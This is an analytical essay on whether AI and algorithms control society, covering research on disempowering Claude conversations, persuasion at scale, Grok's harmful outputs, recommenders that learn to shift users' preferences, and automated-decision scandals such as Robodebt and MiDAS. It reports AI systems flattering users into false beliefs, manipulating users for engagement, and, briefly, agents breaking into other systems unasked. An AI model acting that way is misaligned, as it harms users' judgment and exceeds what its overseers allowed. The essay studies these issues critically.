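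The researchers found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs from Claude in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had taken distorted actions based on what it told them in 0.018%. Some people who had sent a message Claude drafted later told Claude "it wasn't me". The percentages are probably too low, because most people who regret a message have no reason to return and tell Claude.

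Anthropic stresses that users ask for this, and describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. This reading suits the company, though the transcripts partly support it, since users rarely pushed back and often asked outright for a verdict or a script. But a frightened person who asks "am I crazy?" is asking for an opinion and hasn't consented to having a delusion confirmed.

Claude.ai users can rate responses with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgment. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave good ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. These ratings matter because companies use people's preferences to train assistants. Sharma and colleagues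 tested a model of the kind used to represent those preferences in training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

To look for a trend, the researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. The rise also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talk about can't fully explain it. But the users who choose to rate conversations may have changed. For example, if newer models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer users will complain about them, and personal conversations will make up more of the sample even if those conversations haven't changed.

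The study covers one company's product and analyzes each conversation separately, so it can't track a person over months. The rates also depend heavily on the model that did the rating. Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but a model that rated every moderate case as severe could do the same. Because severe cases are rare, even a few mistakes can distort their rate. A rate of 1 in 1,300 is about 7.7 in 10,000, so if the model wrongly rated 4 harmless conversations in every 10,000 as severe, more than half of its severe cases would be false alarms.

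### Dependence

Severe dependence, where a user says they can't get through the day without Claude, appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. Milder dependence is harder to recognise, and users may feel that they are gaining control.

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Most of the researchers worked at Google or a firm called Gemic. Participants most often reported feeling more able to shape their own lives. One business owner's chatbot promised her a presentation for investors, then failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it, partly because she credited it with helping her leave a religious cult. A medical student whose chatbot had given him a made-up figure in investment advice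 said his trust couldn't be broken because he had never trusted the chatbot.

Because they felt better off overall, these users tolerated the mistakes they caught rather than relying on the assistant less. This makes their deference harder to interpret. Some still worried about their reliance. One man who used AI for data analysis said he had to stop himself from asking it to do a simple sum. Participants with unpredictable lives tended to use chatbots for more sensitive matters and reported the largest gains. This is in some tension with Sharma and colleagues' finding that vulnerable users' conversations had more potential for disempowerment.

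All 51 participants were daily users, so the study left out people who had quit because a chatbot disappointed them. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that feeling capable is different from being capable. To find out whether someone depends on an assistant, a researcher would have to take it away and see how they manage. Evidence from schools comes closer to this. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they retained. A student who never learned the method can't fall back on it later. The researchers contrast generative AI with calculators, which leave the reasoning to the student.

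### Rare cases at a large scale

Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs or actions are rare, but a widely used chatbot could still have many of them. Sharma and colleagues assume 100 million conversations a day with a single chatbot. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, about 76,000 conversations a day would have severe potential to distort beliefs, and at 1 in 6,000, about 17,000 would have severe potential to distort actions.

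The 100 million figure is an assumption. Sharma and colleagues call it conservative because ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025. But about 40% of Claude conversations concern software, and ChatGPT's users may want different things. The two products may also answer the same request differently, so the real total could easily be several times higher or lower.

The share of conversations that are severe cases also differs from the share of people who have one. Severe cases cluster among people who are in distress or treat the assistant as an authority, so most users probably have none and a few have a great many. If the cases were spread evenly, more than half of users who start three conversations a day, or about 1,100 a year, would have at least one within a year.

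The total also does not measure the effect of assistants on people's beliefs. Friends also call each other's partners toxic, and people looking for proof of a conspiracy could find it online long before chatbots. Some of the 76,000 would have reached the same belief without an assistant, while others would have given it up if someone had disagreed with them.

Even if AI had caused real harm in every case, this would be a serious public health problem but would not show that AI controls society, because the users came to believe different things. One user comes to believe that he is a prophet and another that her neighbours are spying on her. When Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing with what they already thought. An assistant that agrees with everyone may make people more stubborn, but it doesn't move them all towards one result.

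### The same slant for millions of people

An assistant has a larger effect on average opinion if it gives everyone the same slant. Suppose it moves each of a million people by one point on a 100-point scale. The average changes by a full point if everyone moves in the same direction, but typically by only about a thousandth of a point if each person's direction is random, because the shifts nearly cancel. No single user would notice the difference between these cases.

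Very many people use the same few models. About 60% of the conversations in Sharma and colleagues' December sample were with one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. There is also some evidence that models can pass on a slant. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work by Potter and colleagues and by Yousefi and Madsen on how conversations with chatbots can shift people's political views. Yousefi and Madsen studied chatbots that nobody had told to persuade. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions in people's texts. They also cite two studies in which writing or brainstorming with AI made people's work more alike, although work can become more alike without leaning towards any political side.

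This evidence comes from studies of individuals and doesn't show that a country's opinions have moved because its people use the same assistant. Those opinions may not move far, since people can use competing assistants and still read and talk to each other. Assistants can also simply inform people. An experiment by Luettgau and colleagues found that conversational AI increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet.

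The effect could grow if the shifts from repeated conversations add up, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question. In a hypothetical case, one conversation moves a person's opinion by 10 points, 40% of any shift survives a month, and the person has another such conversation every month. If the shifts simply add, the person's opinion would eventually be about 17 points from the original just after each conversation and about 7 points from it just before the next. If a tenth of the population did this, average opinion would move by about one point. Assuming that the shifts add is generous, because the tenth conversation would probably repeat arguments from the first. But most people who use assistants talk to them far more often than once a month, even if they rarely discuss politics.

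Researchers could test this using software updates. When a company replaces its model, millions of people get a different assistant at about the same time, and the new version can differ a good deal from the old. In the 2025 experiments, a newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one of about the same size. A company could release an update in some regions before others, as in the proposed test of switching off feed ranking in some cities. Researchers would first measure how the two versions differ on, say, immigration or taxes. They would then check whether opinion in the early regions shifted toward the new version's position, and whether the other regions followed after getting the update.

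## Whose aims the systems serve

Writers have variously argued that the aims behind an algorithmic system belong to its owners, to the system itself or to nobody. A company that can replace an AI assistant overnight for millions of users seems to be in charge of it. Any slant in the new version would then be the company's doing, and the claim that AI has taken control would fail because it requires AI to have aims of its own. But the company may not have wanted the slant, or even know that it exists.

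### The governing machine and its owners

The argument that these systems serve their owners is nearly as old as the computer. In December 1948 Le Monde published a review of Norbert Wiener's book *Cybernetics* by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar whom Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique* describes as a philosopher trained in mathematical logic. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would collect facts about production, markets and average human psychology, predict what was likely to happen, and work out the best decision. Politics would become a game in which the state was always the best-informed player. The state could beat everyone else without violence by offering them a choice between ruin and planned cooperation.

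Dubarle didn't expect this soon. People change the rules of politics while they play, and they react to predictions, so the machine's forecasts would keep going wrong. He thought the forecasts could become stable only if a skilled player exploited a largely ignorant public, or if people willingly left their decisions to a privileged few.

Wiener quotes the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950 and revised in 1954. He thinks the governing machine is too crude to take control of humanity on its own. The real danger, in his view, is that a person or a group could use such machines, "though helpless by themselves", to increase their control over everyone else. He adds that political leaders might do the same without machines, by using techniques just as indifferent to people.

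Part of this answer is out of date. Wiener thought the machine could not show a thousandth of a human being's independent, purposive behaviour, and few engineers would say that of an AI agent in 2026. The rest of his answer doesn't depend on how crude the machines are, since a capable machine can serve a ruler even better. Wiener also saw that a machine that learns might not follow its owner's aims. He warns that a learning chess program may turn without notice into a machine that does something else entirely if its designers don't fix the rules of chess as constraints. He compares a learning machine to a genie, which has no obligation to decide as its owner would have.

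The historian Jill Lepore updates the argument that the systems serve their owners in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, published in August 2026. Interviewed for Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she describes people "governed by machines owned by corporations, owned by people who we did not elect". She points out that the US census has used tabulating machines since the late nineteenth century and that Americans have had Social Security numbers since the 1930s. Those tools helped the government do its work, but she thinks the new ones are replacing government by consent. According to Kirkus Reviews' *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, her history covers the Technocracy movement of the 1920s, which wanted scientists and engineers to govern. Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’* reports her conclusion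 that the artificial state only looks machine-driven and is steered by a handful of billionaires, including Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk.

Yet when Martin (2026), in *Author Jill Lepore discusses new book*, asked whether all this was intentional, Lepore replied that "most of it happened by accident". Pollsters, for example, moved from doorsteps to telephones because calling was more efficient. Szalai, in *Rule by automation*, writes that Lepore's book predicts the artificial state will collapse, largely because the billionaires understand only half of what they are doing. Billionaires could have taken control of systems that they didn't create and can't manage very well, but these statements weaken the claim that they steer society. The owners could change the software, but it would take further evidence to show that they get the society they want.

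Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders make a more modest version of the argument in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security, 2025). They write that Americans are already governed *with* AI but won't be fully governed *by* it any time soon. In one of their examples, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, began a programme that pays vendors to use AI to reject requests for treatment deemed wasteful. Schneier and Sanders point out that officials could equally have used AI to approve necessary treatment faster. Officials could have used AI for either policy, so the aim of cutting treatment came from them.

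It is harder to say whose aims a judge serves by consulting an AI assistant. Schneier and Sanders mention Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge who has used AI for a second opinion on what words in a statute ordinarily mean. They don't object to judges choosing their own tools, but worry about one company's product becoming dominant across the courts. A judge who relied on such a product would still be governing with AI, but the company's choices would affect how the law was read in thousands of cases.

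### When owners change their systems

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour posts that started conversations between friends and family over posts from businesses and publishers. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. One executive could therefore change what about two billion people saw, even if the company did worse on its usual measure of success, and nothing in the software prevented it. The emergency changes that Facebook made around the 2020 election are another example of this power.

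The consequences of Facebook's 2018 formula were harder to control. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents copied by a former employee, Frances Haugen. They reportedly showed that Facebook's researchers had found that the formula rewarded outrage, because angry posts attract comments. The researchers had also reportedly found that some publishers and political parties had changed what they posted to suit it. Zuckerberg reportedly resisted some proposed fixes because they might reduce interaction.

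Joseph Jones, who teaches media ethics at West Virginia University, treats the whistleblower's evidence as proof that the owners are the problem. He writes in Scientific American's *AI Doesn’t Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do* that Facebook looked for the perfect amount of provocative material to keep people on the platform. The 2018 change seems to have begun less deliberately than that, but after staff reported the outrage, a person decided to leave the formula in place. Jones also says that even AI's developers don't know exactly how it works, which makes it less likely that owners intend everything their systems do.

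Grok, the assistant made by Musk's company xAI, changed even faster. Companies put written instructions before every conversation with an assistant, and adding one sentence to them can affect all users at once. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the instructions without authorisation, and it reversed the change. In July xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic messages and praising Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction and apologised.

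Both episodes show how much power lies with whoever can edit the instructions, and in May that person was apparently not acting for the company. They also show how imprecise this power is, since xAI presumably didn't want an assistant that praised Hitler. In June, between the two episodes, Musk complained publicly that an answer from Grok about political violence repeated what the "legacy media" said. He disliked his own system's behaviour and had not yet managed to change it, but that doesn't show that Grok had an aim. An assistant's habits come from its training and can persist even when its owner dislikes them.

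### How software could learn to change its users

Dubarle had noticed that a governing machine would work best on predictable people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that software could make people predictable without anyone telling it to. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he considers a program whose only objective is to get clicks. It can get more by learning what users like, but also by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict. Russell suggests that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the program may nudge users towards extremes without any understanding of politics.

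Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed shows a user ten posts a day. Whether she wants politics or gardening depends on her mood, so the software picks correctly about half the time and she clicks on five. If it showed her only fiercely partisan posts instead, she would at first click on three a day. But if twenty days of this made her a committed partisan, she would then click on eight.

| Strategy | Clicks a day, days 1–20 | Clicks a day from day 21 | Clicks in a year |
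| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show what she likes now | 5 | 5 | 1,825 |
| Push partisan posts first | 3 | 8 | 2,820 |

Software that optimizes only for the next click will never push the user to change, because pushing gets three clicks a day instead of five. The push loses 40 clicks over the first twenty days, but if it works, it then gains three a day and comes out ahead on day 34. Software that learns from a whole year's clicks would do better by pushing. Even if the push might fail, and the software would then return to the user's old mixture, pushing would still gain clicks on average if its chance of success was above about 4%. Feeds could therefore have a strong incentive to try to change people, even though experiments have found that feeds change few of them.

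Training can lead the software to show more partisan posts even if the software does no planning. If many versions of it run at once, some will happen to show more of these posts than others. Those versions will get more clicks by the end of the year, and a training process that keeps the versions with the most clicks will also keep this tendency.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this mechanism in simulations in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They distinguish between an incentive that is present, meaning that the behaviour would improve the program's score, and one that training reveals, meaning that a capable enough program would learn to act on it. Even when training reveals an incentive, a program may not pursue it, for instance because the strategy is too hard to find. In the example above, the incentive to push is always present, but training a program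 only on the next click doesn't reveal it.

In their simplest test, a program guesses two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so a program that only tries to predict them would guess zero each time. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero at the next step, and so easy to guess. A bad guess now can therefore make a later one more accurate, much as the partisan posts do.

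Programs with ordinary training ignored the loophole, because each adjustment reduced only the current error. Krueger and colleagues then kept the same objective but added a method called population-based training, which runs several copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs that had used the loophole scored better in these comparisons, so the method copied them more often, and many programs ended up exploiting it.

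They found a similar pattern in a simulated news recommender. With population-based training, the simulated users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further, and the recommender changed its user base more for the same level of accuracy. In the simple tests, they fixed the problem by regularly moving programs between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier bad guesses. This did not work well in the recommender.

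Two years later, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Micah Carroll, Russell and colleagues simulated users whose preferences responded to what they saw. Recommenders trained to maximise long-term engagement learned to shift those preferences. The researchers also showed that a company could estimate such shifts from past data before releasing a recommender, and penalise them in training while keeping some of the engagement.

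Neither paper shows that this happens to real people. Krueger and colleagues state that they built their simulation so that recommendations change users. They tested only whether a training method makes the change larger. Some of the methods involved are used outside simulations. Google researchers have described choosing YouTube recommendations with reinforcement learning, which can reward a program for results many steps later. A company that runs rival versions of its ranking for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks is doing something like population-based training by hand. But no published study seems to show that a deployed feed has learned to make its users more predictable. The accounts that people began to follow can explain the shift that Gauthier and colleagues found on X without this mechanism.

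Researchers with access to a platform's records could check whether its feed gives up clicks early on in order to change users' tastes. Software that has learned to do this should show users posts it predicts they won't click on, and keep pushing in the same direction until their tastes change. A feed also gives up clicks when it tries out new topics to learn what someone likes, but it would then try many topics and drop the ones that person ignores.

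Even if researchers found this pattern, the company would still have set the goal, and the software would have chosen only the means, as in Morris's account of Facebook. If the company switched to rewarding satisfied users, the retrained software would work toward satisfaction instead, perhaps by making people easier to satisfy. This would be a serious loss of control over means, similar to the change Wiener feared in a learning chess machine, but it would not show that the systems have aims of their own.

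*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) tries to avoid this difficulty by arguing that some AI systems are now a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and hold power in their own right. The claim is about function, not consciousness or personhood. As evidence, the paper cites AI systems that screen job applicants, decide on loans and execute trades with little human involvement. Their use is a good reason to write laws for them. But a junior official with a rulebook also decides a great deal, and that doesn't mean the official's own aims govern the country. The paper also describes outcomes that nobody can fully attribute to any one person, but these fit the view that nobody is in control at least as well as the view that AI systems hold power.

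### Rule by nobody

The political theorist Hannah Arendt, whose work inspired Lepore's book, called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody". In *On Violence* (1970) she describes an intricate system of offices in which no person or group is responsible for what happens. She argues that if tyranny is government that doesn't have to answer for itself, rule by nobody is the worst kind, because there is no one left to question. Wiener makes a similar point about organisations that use people as cogs, writing that "it matters little that their raw material is flesh and blood".

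Software could make this worse. If Medicare refuses a patient's scan, the vendor might say it applied the agency's criteria, while the agency might say the vendor reviewed the request, and neither would have to explain the refusal. But the agency wrote the contract and could change it next year. Arendt's argument is about who answers for a decision, and a patient who can't find anyone responsible can't tell whether nobody is in control or someone is in control but avoiding responsibility.

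Competition is a stronger reason to think nobody is in control, because it can constrain even owners who are easy to identify. Suppose two platforms each choose between a calm ranking and one that rewards outrage, and earn the following profits.

| | B ranks calmly | B rewards outrage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A ranks calmly | A 10, B 10 | A 6, B 12 |
| A rewards outrage | A 12, B 6 | A 8, B 8 |

A earns more by rewarding outrage whatever B does. If B doesn't reward outrage, A earns 12 instead of 10, and if B does, A earns 8 instead of 6. The same is true of B, so both reward outrage and earn 8, although both would prefer that neither did, since each would then earn 10. Either owner could change its software at any time, yet neither wants the result.

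Competition constrains some companies less than others. Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders can't dismiss him for accepting lower profits, and in 2018 he said he would accept users spending less time on the site. If Doctorow is right that the platforms' power comes from monopoly, they also have fewer rivals to fear. A government can also change what the platforms earn from each choice. With a fine of 3 for rewarding outrage, A would earn 9 from rewarding outrage instead of 10 from the calm ranking, or 5 instead of 6, depending on what the other platform did, so both platforms would choose the calm ranking. The AI company employees whom Lane cites were asking the US government for something similar. But governments also compete with one another, and one that fears a foreign rival may refuse to impose the fine.

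### States and corporations as artificial agents

In the Scientific American interview, Lepore cites the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's point that modern corporations already behave like the machine people fear, one that pursues a single goal without pity or remorse. Runciman (2023) makes a similar comparison in *The Handover*. He argues that since the seventeenth century people have been building modern states and corporations, which are artificial agents with superhuman powers, and that these agents have taken over the planet. He calls the resulting rise in wealth and life expectancy "the First Singularity", after the futurists' name for a transformation they expect AI to bring.

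Runciman starts from Thomas Hobbes, who in *Leviathan* (1651) described the state as an artificial man that people assemble out of themselves. The state can act on a scale that no individual could match, and it keeps working whoever is in office, which was the point of building it. Runciman doesn't think the state is literally a robot, since nobody can see or touch it. Nor does he think it is an AI, because it has no intelligence of its own, and Hobbes thought groups were usually stupider than their members.

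A corporation can reach a position that most of its members reject. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued this with examples like the following. Three directors agree that their platform should adopt a new ranking only if the old one harms users and the new one would fix the problem.

| Director | Does the old ranking harm users? | Would the new one fix it? | Adopt it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
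| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the board votes on the reasons and accepts the conclusion that follows from those votes, the company adopts the new ranking even though two of its three directors oppose it. The voting procedure alone produces this result, so the company doesn't need a mind of its own.

Runciman's view therefore answers people who say that only a conscious being could rule. But using it to support the claim that AI has taken control changes what the claim means. If states count as AI, then AI already ruled in 1700, and feeds and assistants add nothing to the evidence. Runciman avoids this mistake by keeping states, corporations and AI systems apart and asking how they will deal with one another. He does ask whether the state might combine with the computer in ways that people can't control, but says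 only that this may already be happening. In *Cyborgs Old & New*, a favourable review, Smith takes from the book that states and corporations are the best means of restraining AI, which could hardly be true if AI already controlled them.

The comparison weakens the view that the systems serve their owners even more. Lepore names billionaires, but the legal owner of a feed is a corporation, whose objectives may outlast any chief executive. If a platform's founder retired and the feed's ranking stayed the same, that would suggest that the corporation's aims, or market pressure, had determined the ranking all along.

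### Testing whose aims they are

Asking who gains is the easiest test but the least reliable, because people can gain from something they didn't cause, as umbrella makers do from rain. AI systems can also gain in a sense, because a popular assistant attracts money to build its successor. This doesn't show that the systems have aims, since Butler's watches, which had none, also spread because they were useful.

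A more informative question is who can change a system's objective, how quickly, and at what cost. People set the objectives or instructions in the Facebook, Grok and Medicare cases, and at Facebook and xAI they also changed them. This is good evidence that people control these systems' goals, but much weaker evidence that they can foresee the results. Cost matters because an owner who can change an objective in the software, but would go bankrupt by doing so, has less control than that ability implies.

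The best test is to change something and see what persists. The three answers make different predictions.

| Change | If the aims are the owner's | If they are the system's own | If they are nobody's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The owner sets a new objective | The system pursues the new one | The old result returns by another route | The results change until competition forces the owner to go back |
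| A new owner with other wishes takes over | The results follow the new owner's wishes | The results stay the same | The results stay much the same |
| A law binds all competitors equally | Owners comply or look for loopholes | The system looks for a way round the law | The results change, and many owners are relieved |

Persistent behaviour alone isn't enough to show that a system has an aim of its own, as Musk's trouble with Grok illustrates. Further training should weaken a habit left over from earlier training, while a system with its own aim would look for new ways to reach the same result. A company could test for this on a copy of its software, but would have to repeat the test for every new version, since Krueger and colleagues found that changing the training method can bring out behaviour that the same objective had not produced before. AI agents that break into other companies'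 systems unasked are better candidates than feeds for having their own aims. Even for them, taking forbidden steps towards a goal that someone set is different from pursuing the goal after that person has withdrawn it.

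## When algorithms decide about people and officials can overrule them

Organisations that use software to score people usually keep a person formally in charge. A bank employee signs the loan refusal, and a judge signs the sentence. Under the no-override premise, these people accept the software's outputs even when they have good reason to reject them.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, actual control over it. A manager has formal authority if the rules let her decide. But if she knows little about the options and always approves what her deputy recommends, the deputy has real authority. Software can take the deputy's place, particularly when checking its output takes much longer than accepting it.

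A job title gives a program neither kind of authority. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would take charge of public procurement, to keep corruption out of government contracts. The state technology agency had developed Diella with Microsoft, and it had started that year as an assistant on the government's website for public services. The presidential decree on the new cabinet gave Diella no powers. It made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", so legal responsibility stayed with a person. If officials routinely gave each contract to whichever bidder Diella ranked first, the program and whoever wrote its ranking criteria would share effective authority over those contracts, even without the title.

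### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign off on whatever the software recommends. In a German case, the scoring and the sign-off took place at different companies. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked for details, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its clients made the actual decisions.

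The case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The European judges concluded that when a lender draws strongly on a score, calculating the score is already an automated decision under Article 22. They also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

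Article 22 therefore prohibits such scoring unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. The safeguards include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

The judges looked at who had effective authority, but the fact they relied on doesn't fully establish who did. Banks might have refused many of the same applicants without a score, for example because they had several unpaid loans. Bank managers also choose to buy the score and set the cut-off. If they lower the cut-off, some applicants who would have been refused get loans, even though SCHUFA's software hasn't changed. The score can therefore determine the outcome for each applicant while managers still control the lending policy.

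In a later case, C-203/22, an Austrian operator refused a customer a phone contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made, according to Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision*. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* notes that the judges again treated the calculation of the score as the automated decision, even though the phone company might seem to have made it. The credit agency must explain the procedure and principles it used but need not hand over the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. SCHUFA reformed its score in 2026, and PwC Legal links the reforms to concerns that grew after the two rulings. An explanation helps a customer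 spot a mistake, but someone at the company must still be willing to correct it.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In Michigan, software took over almost the whole process of accusing people of unemployment fraud. The state's unemployment agency was under financial pressure, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor found that it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. In October 2013 the agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS).

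The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later described how the system worked. The software flagged a case, sent the claimant a questionnaire, decided whether there had been fraud, issued the notice and began to collect the money. A person could do any of these steps instead, except producing the questionnaire. The fraud decision came from logic trees, or chains of if-then rules. According to the appeal judgment in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, published on FindLaw, failing to return the questionnaire or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud. The finding became final unless the claimant protested within 30 days. Months or years later, the state might take the money from the person's wages or tax refund.

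The often-quoted 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from an early review of part of the caseload. The state re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of a later, fuller review, which covered every case in which the claimant had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed.

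| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings of fraud reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups together | 62,784 | 70% |

A person could still owe money after a reversal. The agency said most of these claimants had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

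Investigators may have caught some of the computer's mistakes, or the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases. Either way, 44% is a very high share of findings to withdraw after a person has handled the case. Part of the explanation is in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which covers the first half of the cases with staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, so they seemed to have worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. An investigator who applies the same faulty rule as the software will make the same mistake.

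Appeals did little to correct the errors because they settled only 4,955 of the fraud cases, about 7% of the total. The agency later reversed 70% of the remaining findings. In 2015, someone could have concluded from the small number of appeals that the system was working well.

The agency stopped automating fraud decisions in August 2015, after 22 months, and had trained staff make them instead. It refunded $20.8 million after its review. In January 2024 a state court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people. Carr reports that many of the plaintiffs had had wages taken or lost their homes.

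### Robodebt

Australia made a similar averaging mistake for longer and on a much larger scale. From July 2015 to November 2019 the government used an automated system, soon known as Robodebt, to look for social security overpayments. The system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in a period, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. The government issued a debt to anyone who could not explain a difference.

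Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of a year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no earnings while on benefits. Averaging spreads her income evenly over 26 fortnights, at A$500 each, so she seems to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. To clear herself, she needs payslips, perhaps from an employer she left years ago.

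A compliance officer used to handle every investigation, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017). AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes a finding by a Royal Commission, a public inquiry, that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them during Robodebt's online phase.

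The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, and recovered A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). No single error rate describes the scheme. Every debt based on averaging alone was legally invalid, but some of those people may still have owed something. Officials had calculated the debts of about 202,000 others in the class action from payslips, bank statements and similar information.

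An early investigation by the Ombudsman was more reassuring than it should have been. Gizmodo Australia reported in 2017 that he found a "discrepancy rate" of 20% to be consistent with the old manual process. This was roughly the share of people found to owe nothing after they explained the difference, so it missed anyone who owed nothing but couldn't prove it. Even with the same error rate, an agency that sends fifty times as many letters also sends fifty times as many wrong ones.

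People did override Robodebt's outputs, but only one case at a time. A tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but each decision helped only the person who had complained, and the system kept sending letters to everyone else. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded a test case brought by one recipient, Deanna Amato. Lawyers filed the class action the same month.

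When the class action first settled in 2021, the judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence, and a larger settlement followed, with A$475 million in compensation. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia judge who approved it wrote that the government had kept the scheme going despite the tribunal's decisions and legal advice that averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

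Neither MiDAS nor Robodebt needed advanced AI. The Royal Commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described a rigid "system of business rules" that would stay the same until a person changed it. A clerk could have averaged the incomes by hand. Software let the agencies accuse people faster than staff could check the accusations, and both agencies treated a missing reply as grounds for deciding against the person.

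In most individual cases, the no-override premise was close to true. But people chose the rules, and in Australia ministers and officials kept them after others had pointed out their flaws. This is much better evidence that people use algorithms to govern than that algorithms are in control.

Some newer systems do not let officials override individual decisions. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) reports that an automated program now calculates support packages for older Australians. A human assessor examines the person and enters the data but cannot change the result.

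### Judges, call screeners and recruiters

Judges usually have more time for each case and more independence than benefits staff. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled, in *State v. Loomis*, that a judge may consider a score from the risk-assessment program COMPAS when sentencing someone but must not let it determine the sentence. The judge therefore has formal authority over the sentence, but finding out who has effective authority takes evidence from many cases.

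Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, where judges receive risk scores for people convicted of certain crimes. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, they report that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But judges often departed from the tool's recommendations, imprisoning many people for whom it had recommended an alternative and showing leniency towards young defendants, whom it tends to rate as high-risk. The premise that officials don't override algorithms is therefore false for these judges. Overall, Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable fall in imprisonment or reoffending.

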